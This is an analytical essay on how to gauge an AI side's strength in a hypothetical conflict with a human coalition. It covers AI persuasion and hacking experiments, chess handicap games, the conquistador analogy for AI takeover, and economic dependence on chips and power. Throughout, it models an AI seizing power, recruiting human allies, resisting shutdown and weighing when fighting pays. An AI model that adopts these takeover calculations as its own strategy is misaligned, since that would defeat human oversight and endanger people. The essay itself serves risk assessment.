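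*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, supports the same explanation. An AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no stated aim of persuading anyone, did about as well as one instructed to persuade. An AI instructed to persuade without evidence did much worse than all the others.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

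Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. This fading would matter little to an AI side trying to sway a committee vote within days, but to keep an alliance divided for a year, it would have to keep talking to the alliance's members.

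In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to moving 1 person in 100 and 21 people in 100.

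In the ten-person example, an effect of 21 in 100 would remove about the two people needed to break up the coalition, while an effect of 1 in 100 would remove nobody. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champions, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no sign of this outside the laboratory.

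This is good evidence against mass persuasion as a source of AI strength today, but weaker evidence about a conflict, in which the people who matter might be a few hundred officials, engineers and officers. Many of them use AI systems at work all day, and some would have to talk to the AI side to negotiate. They would know they were dealing with an opponent, but it is unclear whether that knowledge protects people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 participants, that a short general warning made people less susceptible. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Neither study involved an AI that participants had reason to regard as an enemy, and people may well treat a fact differently when they distrust its source.

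The experiments also leave out most of what an opponent would try, including manipulation, bribes and threats. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The conversations took place in text between strangers, so a long-time colleague who phones to object may still be more persuasive than any model.

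### Physical work

Software cannot replace a failed electrical transformer, so an AI side would need machines or willing people to do such work to hold out for long against humans.

A test of physical ability might put an AI system in control of a robot, set it several tasks and count its successes. The average success rate could overstate how well the robot would do real jobs, which are chains of tasks. If it succeeds at single tasks 60% of the time and the chances are independent, it will finish a job of five tasks about 8% of the time. Allowing one retry for each failed task raises that to about 42%. Even 42% may be too high, because the average may include some tasks that the robot always fails, and retrying those would not help.

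A high score on narrow work can also mislead. A production line is about as favourable a setting as a robot could have, because the parts are familiar, the lighting is good, and a person can step in to fix problems. Even there, a robot that packed parts with 95% success per item would pack twenty in a row without a failure only 36% of the time.

In a conflict, the other side would try to make the robot fail, and no ally would be there to pick up what it dropped. People routinely do this kind of work in bad weather and with improvised tools. The number of robots also matters, as it does for agents, and building a robot takes longer than starting another copy of a program.

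### Strategic judgment

A side that can predict events can plan better, and forecasting contests measure part of that ability. Contestants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. People and machines can answer the same questions at the same time, so the comparison between them can be fair.

Forecasting contests may also resemble a conflict less than tests of hacking or persuasion do. Most of the events in a forecasting contest do not change because someone has predicted them, and hardly anyone tries to mislead the forecasters. In a conflict, the opponent hides its intentions, plants false signals and changes its plans once it learns what the other side expects. A good forecaster might cope with that, but a high score on public questions wouldn't establish it, or show that the forecaster could turn probabilities into a plan.

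### Why the scores do not add up to one number

The results so far look like this:

| Domain | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Took over an unstaffed, hardened network in 23 of 23 completed runs | CISA's attack team took over two staffed, real networks |
| Hacking, avoiding detection | 52% success for GPT-6 Astra | Staff caught CISA's team at one of two organizations |
| Persuasion, one open conversation | Opinion moved by about 13 points | 8.3 points for elite debaters, 6.9 for canvassers |
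| Persuasion, eight weeks of covert argument | Opinion moved by about 1 point | No human persuaders took part |
| Raising small donations | 21 pence more per person | 7 pence more for canvassers |

AI's capability profile is uneven even within a single domain. AI is more persuasive than the best people tested in an open conversation but has little effect when it argues covertly, and GPT-6 Astra scores far higher at breaking into simulated networks than at avoiding detection. Physical work and strategic judgment would each need a separate row in the profile.

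The rows can't simply be averaged, because they have no common unit. To combine a network takeover, a one-point shift in opinion and a penny given to charity, someone would first have to decide how much each would contribute to winning. Success rates are just as hard to compare, because they depend on how difficult the testers made the tasks. Replacing the two hardest tasks in a set of ten with easy ones would raise an AI system's score without making it more capable.

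Suppose, however, that someone had solved this problem and could express every ability as a strength on one scale. The way to combine them would still depend on whether one ability can stand in for another. If it can, strengths add. If each is indispensable, the side is only as strong as its weakest ability. Imagine a lopsided AI system with a strength of 9 in digital work and 1 in physical work, and a balanced one with 4 in each. Both face the ten people whose combined strength is 8:

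| Rule | Lopsided system (9 and 1) | Balanced system (4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | g = 10, wins 56% of the time | g = 8, wins 50% of the time |
| Weakest link | g = 1, wins 11% of the time | g = 4, wins 33% of the time |

The lopsided system is the more dangerous opponent under the first rule but by far the less dangerous one under the second, even though no abilities have changed.

Most real conflicts probably lie between the two rules. Economists model such cases by raising each score to a power r, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/r. At r = 1 this is an ordinary average, which ranks the systems as the sum does. As r falls, the weaker score counts for more, and for very large negative values only the weakest score matters. The two systems change places at r = 1/2, where both come out at 4. (The square roots of 9 and 1 average 2, as do the square roots of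 4 and 4, and 2 squared is 4.) Deciding which system is stronger therefore requires knowing whether r is above or below 1/2 for the conflict in question, which tests of hacking or robotics cannot determine.

The best way to combine scores for different abilities depends on what the AI side is trying to do. If it wants to cause enough damage to make a coalition back down, one outstanding ability may be enough, and adding the scores is more accurate. If it has to keep data centres running for years while people try to stop it, one missing ability could make it fail. But it may be able to work around a weakness. An AI that cannot repair a transformer could hire someone who can, and people might accept the job without knowing whom they were working for. Persuasion and money would then partly substitute for robots. A gift of 21 pence to a children's charity is very weak evidence of how many people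 would do such work knowingly.

The choice of rule also determines which new results should change an estimate. Under the sum, raising the lopsided system's digital strength from 9 to 12 increases g from 10 to 13. Under the weakest-link rule, the same change adds nothing, while an improvement in physical work from 1 to 2 doubles g. If physical work is indispensable, a modest improvement in robots should therefore change the estimate more than another result like the one on Zero Energy. General capability indices, which reduce many test scores to a single figure, implicitly use such a rule. Under any rule, faults in the scores also affect the result, and one possible fault is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

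### When defenders have the same tools

Almost all these tests give AI to only one side, but in a conflict the human coalition would also have AI, at least at first. SpecterOps (2026), the firm that helped build Zero Energy, has announced plans to use OpenAI's cyber models to look for weaknesses in customers' networks, with their permission. The same kind of model that broke into the range can therefore help fix weaknesses in a real network before an attack.

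A test that measures only how much AI helps attackers will overstate their net gain if AI also helps defenders. Suppose attack and defence each start with a strength of 1, and an attack's chance of success is the attacker's share of their combined strength, so it starts at 50%. If AI multiplies the attacker's strength by five and leaves the defender's unchanged, the chance rises to 5/6, or 83%. If AI also triples the defender's strength, the chance is 5/8, or 63%.

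In persuasion, too, each side could use a model to argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have access to the best systems, power may pass to the companies that build them, since those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A simpler defence is for whoever controls the channel to limit how fast and how much anyone can write. This could remove much of the AI's lead, which disappeared at human length and speed.

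Defenders who have the tools may not use them well. The organization that never responded to CISA's attackers had missed the real warnings among false alarms, and a model that produced more alerts would have made things worse. The coalition would also face the earlier problem of deciding which of its own AI systems to trust, particularly if both sides used copies of the same model. In the calculation above, a coalition that stopped trusting its AI and switched it off would lose its factor of three, and the attacker's chance would return to 83%, the figure from the one-sided test.

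## How far skill makes up for fewer resources

A side that is better at hacking, persuasion and planning can still lose to an opponent with far more people, machines and money. Predicting when this would happen requires an exchange rate between skill and resources, meaning how large a resource deficit the more skilful side can have and still win half the time.

Real conflicts rarely show how much skill can make up for fewer resources, because the side with the better generals often has the bigger budget too. Handicap games separate skill from resources. In chess, a stronger player can start without a knight, a rook or the queen, and the players can repeat the game until their average score is stable. If they score evenly when the stronger player starts without a knight, that player's extra skill is worth a knight.

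Chess also has a scale for skill, the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, with a draw counting as half a win. This is the contest function f/(f + g) again, with each player's strength equal to 10^(rating/400). We can therefore measure a handicap in rating points or as a multiple of the weaker player's strength.

### One amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. With an estimated rating of 1,100 against Stockfish's 3,549, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. titotal then took pieces away from Stockfish, left it at full strength and played on:

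| Stockfish started without | titotal's extra material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | titotal lost 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Two wins each |
| Rook | 14% | titotal's first win came after about 50 games |
| Knight | 8% | titotal lost every game |

The percentages use the traditional piece values, which are 39 points for a full set without the king and 9 for a queen. Elo estimates are crude for such mismatched players, but if they are taken at face value, the queen multiplied titotal's strength by about 12 million, or added roughly 2,800 Elo points.

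titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Exchanging all the bishops and knights turns a lead of 39 points to 30 into one of 27 to 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50% and leaves far fewer ways to go wrong.

Starting a rook ahead helped titotal far less than starting two bishops ahead, although a rook is worth only one point less by the usual values. A rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. A count of a coalition's forces would similarly overstate its strength if it gave full weight to units that were months away from being usable.

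titotal was answering an argument by Robert Miles, who compared humanity's position against a much smarter AI to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, where the details don't matter because the amateur is going to lose. But an amateur with an extra queen can win. titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome, and made no claim to know how large it would be in a real conflict.

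The rate also depends on the players' skill, because extra resources are worth more to people who know how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to international master, one title below grandmaster. He puts it at about 600 points when a player rated 2,400 faces one rated 1,800, and at perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds.

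### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish was poorly suited to this measurement because it chooses the move that does best against the best possible reply. That works well in a level game, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, and it cannot identify which losing position a person would find hardest to win.

Suppose a program in this situation can either make a quiet move, which gives it a 5% chance of winning against a certain person, or set a trap, which the person will miss 30% of the time. If the person sees the trap, the program loses at once. A program that assumes perfect replies treats the trap as a certain loss and plays the quiet move. One that estimates how people really reply sets the trap and wins six times as often.

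More calculation can make a chess program worse at playing with a handicap. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested two search methods in games where the program started without its queen against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, the program won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. As it searched deeper, it played more like the best engines in normal chess, which are weaker when playing with a handicap.

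Joshi's alternative searches the program's own moves as deeply as before but assumes that the opponent searches less deeply. For each position where the opponent is to move, the program briefly searches the replies, records how often that search chose each one, and from then on assumes that the opponent will choose among them in those proportions. With this method, the win rate rose at every step, from 37% to 58% to 82%.

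The program in these tests was Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. The network had seldom encountered a board with pieces missing from the start. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), its play deteriorated as the handicap grew, and when bishops were missing it neglected weak pawns as if the bishops still guarded them. For the first year the volunteers relied on a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. They then trained networks for particular handicaps, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes these networks as much stronger.

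Two matches show how much difference the training made. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played at knight odds against the version with contempt alone, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played a specialized network, winning one game, losing six and drawing seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also reports that in the fastest games of each match, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. The ratio of the human's points to the program's therefore fell from 3 to 1 to 1 to 4, which in the contest function is a twelvefold increase in the program's strength. Sixteen games are too few to trust the exact factor, but the direction fits all the later results.

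At queen odds, the change is large enough to show up on the ratings of Lichess, the website where the programs play:

| Program giving queen odds | Lichess rating a person needs to break even |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | Below 1,200 in blitz or 1,600 in rapid (titotal's ratings) |
| Leela with contempt | About 1,800 in rapid |
| Leela with a queen-odds network and Joshi's search | About 2,550 in blitz |

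Blitz games last a few minutes and rapid games somewhat longer. The middle figure comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, estimated the last figure in March 2025 for games of five minutes plus three seconds per move. His estimates for the smaller handicaps were 3,050 at rook odds and 3,200 at knight odds. The world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, had a rating of 3,131.

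The rate looks just as different when measured in material. titotal broke even with 18% more material than Stockfish. *LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum discussion of the adapted programs, estimates that players rated below 1,500 may need the program to give up its queen and both rooks, depending on the time limit. They would then start with 39 points of material against the program's 20, or 95% more.

The rules and pieces were the same, but titotal had measured only what Stockfish could overcome, whose developers had never tuned it for the task. Undiscovered ability is a general source of error in testing AI. Here nobody had hidden it; the better program did not exist yet, and Stockfish's superhuman rating did not show how much better a program could do. Like the hacking scores, titotal's result is only a lower limit on what skill can overcome, unless someone can show that no better adaptation is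 possible.

Some of the improvement might occur only against human opponents, which would matter if a coalition used AI to choose its moves. One member of a chess forum argued that such tricks probably work less well on other programs. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disagreed because avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In his team's tests, the odds programs were also far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thought the advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear.

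A program that exploits its opponents risks being exploited itself, as *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random can't be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent every time, until the opponent switches to scissors. Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur, seems to have found a similar counter to the program's play. In the same forum thread as Kaufman, he posted three drawn blitz games at rook odds. In two of them, he blocked the position and then moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves while the program failed to find a way through.

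A draw like that might be enough for a human coalition that aims to hold the AI side in check, but it also suits an AI side that only wants to keep running.

Human players also adapted in more conventional ways. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, Navara prepared for his match by playing through more than 250 of the program's games by hand and drawing up five rules for himself, including to exchange queens when possible and keep the position quiet. People who beat the programs have usually lost to them many times first. A coalition in its first conflict with an AI side would have no earlier conflicts to study, and might not get a second chance if it lost.

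### What extra time is worth

The most lopsided results all come from fast games. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, played sixteen games against LeelaKnightOdds at knight odds, with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move. He lost 14–2, with one win and two draws. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, notes that this was comparatively good, since other players in the world's top fifty had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be about even with ten minutes each and five extra seconds per move.

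The best evidence for the effect of time comes from Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, who played the same handicap at two speeds. In games of ten minutes plus three seconds per move, he had won one, drawn fourteen and lost 62 (Kaufman, 2024, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In January 2025 he played eight games with an hour plus thirty seconds per move, about seven times as long, and won the match with two wins, five draws and one loss (Kaufman, in another thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*).

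The extra time improved Benjamin's odds from 8:69 to 9:7, multiplying his relative strength by about eleven. Nakamura gained less when the missing piece was a rook instead of a knight. He lost his later blitz match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, about a threefold improvement by the same measure, and he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. The two players are very different and the matches were short, but time seems to be worth at least as much as a substantial piece.

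In chess, having more material no longer guarantees a win, even in slow games. In November 2025, nineteen players met in Jerusalem for games of 90 minutes plus thirty seconds per move, most of them at rook odds, meaning the program started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the program won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. It moved at blitz speed on a home computer while playing up to a dozen games at once. Stockfish later graded the moves of every player who beat it at 97% accuracy or higher.

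The players in Jerusalem had an average rating of 2,166 from FIDE, the world chess federation, so the program performed like a player rated 2,321 in normal chess. That figure may be somewhat low, because many of the players were teenagers whose ratings had probably not caught up with their ability. In blitz at the same handicap, against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, the program performed at 2,909. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a slow game is now fair for a player with a FIDE rating of about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds. The knight-odds figure is above Benjamin's rating, and Kaufman notes that Benjamin won before a major upgrade in February 2025.

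Even one extra second per move noticeably weakens the program's results. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 games in which the program started without its queen and the person without only a knight. With three minutes per game, or an equivalent limit, the program scored more than 86% against masters and grandmasters. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and the program's performance fell by over a hundred points. Beating it took over 70 moves on average, so the extra second added more than a minute to a three-minute game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that just one person, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead at this speed, by 20 to 14. The program was using a network trained for rook odds, so this handicap did not yet have a dedicated program.

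Online results may slightly overstate the programs' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who begin to win regularly quit or move to a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing stay interested. It also suggests that people tend to copy the program's fast pace. The players in Jerusalem and in the 2026 challenge were competing for prizes, which makes those results more reliable.

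The resources a human coalition would need to offset an AI's greater skill would depend on who sets the pace of the conflict. In chess, a faster player still has to wait for the opponent to move, but in a conflict an AI side could act a thousand times while a committee considered its first reply. Measures that slow the conflict down, such as taking networks offline or requiring signatures on paper, could then help the coalition more than additional forces would.

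### Whether the world leaves more room for skill than chess

Some critics of titotal's experiment think chess greatly understates what intelligence can do. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, because the game is too small for more skill to help. Chess leaves more room for skill, and the world should leave even more because it allows vastly more actions. titotal grants much of this and lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent side.

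Others reply that having more options does not make all of them useful. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, and a much cleverer forecaster would hardly do better, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast. Physical limits matter too. titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your server farm. A critic answers that the cleverer side would have hidden the fight until it was too late to launch a missile.

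These arguments are partly about different kinds of contest. Skill can probably help a lot in finding software flaws but only a little in protecting a building that someone has already targeted, so there may be no single rate at which skill makes up for fewer resources in the real world. The outcome then depends heavily on which kind of contest decides the conflict, and a side that can choose the contest has an advantage that no fixed starting position includes.

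Chance is easier to pin down. A more general contest function gives F a probability of winning of

f^m / (f^m + g^m),

where m is smaller the more luck is involved. A side three times as strong as its opponent wins 90% of the time at m = 2, 75% at m = 1 and 63% at m = 0.5. But at f = g the result is 50% for every m. Luck therefore doesn't change the exchange rate at which the sides are even. It helps whichever side is behind, and this could be a clever AI with few resources or a large coalition that is being outplayed.

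The most serious difference between chess and a conflict may be that chess pieces cannot change sides.

### The conquest of Mexico

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell two years later. Viewed as a handicap game, this was a win from a far greater disadvantage than queen odds, in which the stronger chess player starts without a queen.

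Daniel Kokotajlo used it in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, together with Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Incas and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. He argued that an AI would not need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. In all three cases, he wrote, a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy overcame societies with far greater resources. He acknowledged that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail and did not think they proved anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

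The obvious objection is that disease also helped the conquerors. Another textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, describes how smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and weakened its army, and credits it as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the conquest. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. That is a fair point, but Afonso mostly took trading ports, a much smaller achievement than bringing down an empire. A list of three famous successes also leaves out failed expeditions, so it can show that such conquests are possible but not how likely they are.

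More importantly, the headcount leaves out Cortés's allies. He had held Tenochtitlán once and lost it, so horses and cannon were not enough by themselves. He retook the city in 1521 "with new Indian allies", according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, and even then the siege lasted three months.

A simple calculation shows how much allies can distort the apparent exchange rate. Suppose an empire has M fighters, A of them go over to the invaders, and each of the 600 invaders is worth q local fighters. The sides are even when M − A = A + 600q, so

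q = (M − 2A)/600.

Suppose M is 60,000, an invented figure. If nobody changes sides, each invader has to be worth 100 local fighters. That number falls to 50 if 15,000 change sides, and to 10 if 27,000 do. At 30,000 the invaders need no fighting skill at all, because the local forces on the two sides are equal. Deaths from smallpox among the empire's remaining fighters would lower q further. Someone who knew only that 600 men had defeated an empire with 60,000 fighters would greatly overestimate the value of Spanish skill and weapons.

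Winning allies also takes skill, though a different kind. Cortés could exploit resentments the Aztec empire had created, and Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war. For AI, the conquests are therefore weak evidence that a small, clever force can defeat a united opponent, and better evidence that its opponents may be divided.

Members of a human coalition weaken it more by switching sides than by staying away. In the ten-person example, with an AI of strength 4, the coalition's chance of winning falls from 67% to 62% if two members stay away, and to 52% if they join the AI side and each add 1 to its strength. Cortés's allies had their own reasons to want the Aztec empire gone, and an AI side would similarly need to offer something people wanted enough to switch.

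## Economic leverage: which side can do without the other

A side can get its way without fighting if its opponent needs what it supplies. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the classic definition of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. B depends more on A the more B wants what A supplies and the harder it is to get elsewhere.

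The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied much the same idea to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s Germany bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and some of its neighbours, while their goods made up only a small share of German trade. Either side could have stopped trading, but that would have hurt the smaller countries far more, which gave Germany influence over them. Hirschman added that the harm depends on how long and how painful a country's search for other partners would be.

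### Dividing what the two sides produce together

Game theory can quantify dependence. Suppose people and AI systems produce something together and have to divide it. The *Shapley value* gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose people alone produce 100, AI alone produces 20, and the two together produce 200. If people come first, they contribute 100 and AI adds 100. If AI comes first, it contributes 20 and people add 180. Averaging each side's contribution over the two orders gives people 140 and AI 60.

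Now suppose AI alone could produce 120, perhaps because robots have learned to do the repairs. People still bring 100 if they come first, but they add only 80 if they come second, so their share falls to 90 and AI's rises to 110. Human ability hasn't changed, and neither has joint output. If people produce h alone and AI produces a alone, then

human share = (200 + h − a)/2.

Each one-unit rise in a, what AI can do alone, moves half a unit from people to AI. An equal fall in h, what people can do without AI, has the same effect. If people forgot how to work without AI and h fell from 100 to 60, they would lose 20, the same as if a had risen by 40.

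In the second case, 100 and 120 add up to more than 200. This makes sense if each figure is what one side could produce with all the land, power stations and chips to itself, since only one side can have them all. But then AI gets 110 by cooperating and 120 by driving people out. If fighting used up or destroyed nothing and the loser got nothing, AI would do better by fighting whenever its chance of winning was above 11 in 12, or about 92%. In the first case it would get 60 by cooperating and 20 by winning, so no chance of winning would make a fight worthwhile. Becoming self-sufficient can therefore give a side both a bigger share and a reason to fight for the rest.

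Having a second supplier helps people, as Emerson's definition implies. In the earlier example, one AI produces 20 alone. If there are instead two such systems, competing with each other, and either can do everything the two can do together, the Shapley value gives people about 153 and each system about 23. If the two systems bargain as one, people get 140 again.

To measure economic leverage, we need to estimate what each side could do alone over a specified period. The period matters because a side that could manage alone for a month might not manage for ten years.

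### What AI needs from people

People make the chips, run the power stations, build the data centres and replace the parts that break. Their leverage depends partly on how hard these things are to get elsewhere. Shortages are a clue, because if buyers with almost unlimited money still have to wait for something, they probably have no good substitute for it.

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice as much as now, and warns that the expansion is straining grids and disrupting equipment supplies (summarized in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and calls power grids, rather than chips, the real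 bottleneck.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (slides, June 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, on a scale of two to six years. These bottlenecks remain even though five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

A bottleneck in building new data centres is weaker evidence about the ones already running. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the AI side would stop growing but would keep its existing chips. Suppose one chip in ten failed each year and nobody replaced it. Half of them would still be working after six and a half years. The inputs differ enormously in how soon their loss would matter (the times here are rough guesses):

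| What people could withhold | When existing AI systems would suffer | What would end the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and grid operation | Hours or days, once backup power runs out | Power supplies that AI could run itself |
| Repairs | Weeks to years, as parts fail | Capable robots and a stock of spare parts |
| Chips | Years, as old chips wear out | Automated mines and factories |
| Construction | Hardly at all, though growth would stop | Robots that can build |

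A coalition that needs results within a week would therefore have to rely on electricity for leverage, and how much it has would vary by region. According to Kitson, the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030 and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, while renewables meet around 70% of data centres' needs in the European Union. People have to keep delivering fuel to gas and coal plants but not to solar and wind farms, although they still have to keep the grid in balance.

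Who controls the electricity supply also matters. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that some American developers are building their own gas generators because grid connections take so long. This moves control of the power supply from the electricity company to the data centre's owner, though the owner still depends on gas suppliers. The article also reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025. A turbine maker would therefore lose a lot of business by joining a boycott, and a boycott that one large supplier refuses to join may achieve very little.

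Members of a human coalition would not suffer equally either. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A similar country-by-country calculation for AI services would be a good start on measuring how much humans depend on AI.

Some of this human leverage is probably temporary. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely in the near term, but that investment in removing them could push demand higher than expected after 2030. Even then, AI would depend on people to run the new factories unless it could replace them too.

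### What people would lose without AI

The obvious proxy for AI's leverage is the share of work people have handed to it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,106 employed adults. A fifth of them said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Among people who do a given kind of task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing software and computer systems.

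AI did all or nearly all of the work much less often. This was the case for 10% of people who design software and systems, and for fewer than 7% of people doing each of the nine other kinds of task. Workers used only 6% of AI's output unchanged, and about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

Futurism's *Task Masters* covers an earlier Epoch AI survey with a different question, in which 20% of full-time workers said AI had taken over tasks they used to do themselves. The two 20% figures therefore measure different things. Someone who used to do a task can probably still do it, but a contractor who used to do it may have found other work.

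The time savings are also modest so far. In the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. If that is the saving for a week, it is 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour job. The most common uses were looking things up, writing and coming up with ideas, all of which people did without AI a few years ago.

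On this evidence, h is still close to what people and AI produce together. If AI added 3% to human output and could do nothing alone, the Shapley value would give people more than 98% of the total. But surveys miss AI that workers don't notice because it is built into software, and an average can hide a few essential uses. A coalition that relied on AI to defend its networks could lose far more from a shutdown than the hours saved in its offices would suggest.

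The share of delegated work also doesn't measure how long it would take to adjust, which was Hirschman's question. Suppose two companies would each lose 20% of their output on the day AI stopped and would then recover at a steady rate. One still employs people who know the work and needs four weeks to recover, so it loses 0.4 weeks' worth of output. The other has to hire and train new staff and needs two years, so it loses 10.4 weeks' worth, 26 times as much. A survey of delegated work could give both companies the same score.

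A company could measure how long it would take to recover from losing AI by switching it off in one department for a week and recording what stopped, what slowed down and who still knew how to do the work. The test would underestimate recovery time, because the department could still get help from suppliers and colleagues whose AI was running. It would still be a better measure of dependence than a survey of how often people use chatbots.

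A government that shut down AI would also face political opposition. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. A shutdown would end much of that spending, and the companies, builders and investors affected would object, as would users. Economists have offered people money to give up Facebook for a month to find out what it is worth to them. The same experiment with AI would give a rough idea of how unpopular a shutdown would be, though people's answers would probably depend on whether they thought the AI was dangerous.

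### Trade as a reason for peace

If each side has something the other wants, both lose by fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use this idea to argue for giving AI systems legal rights. They argue that people and AIs with different goals are by default in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. In their example, mutual peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing.

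A treaty would not help, because if either side broke it and won, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. AIs would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but the sides can repeat it, while a successful attack happens only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

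Salib and Goldstein's argument can fail if an AI discounts future gains, valuing them less the later they come. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth d times the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which is above 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At one exchange a day, an AI would have to value a gain a year from now at least 80% as much as the same gain today. The condition is much easier to meet with thousands of exchanges a day, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts.

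They acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when both sides would gain more from trade, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. They hope that legal rights would signal peaceful intentions and that repeated trade would build trust.

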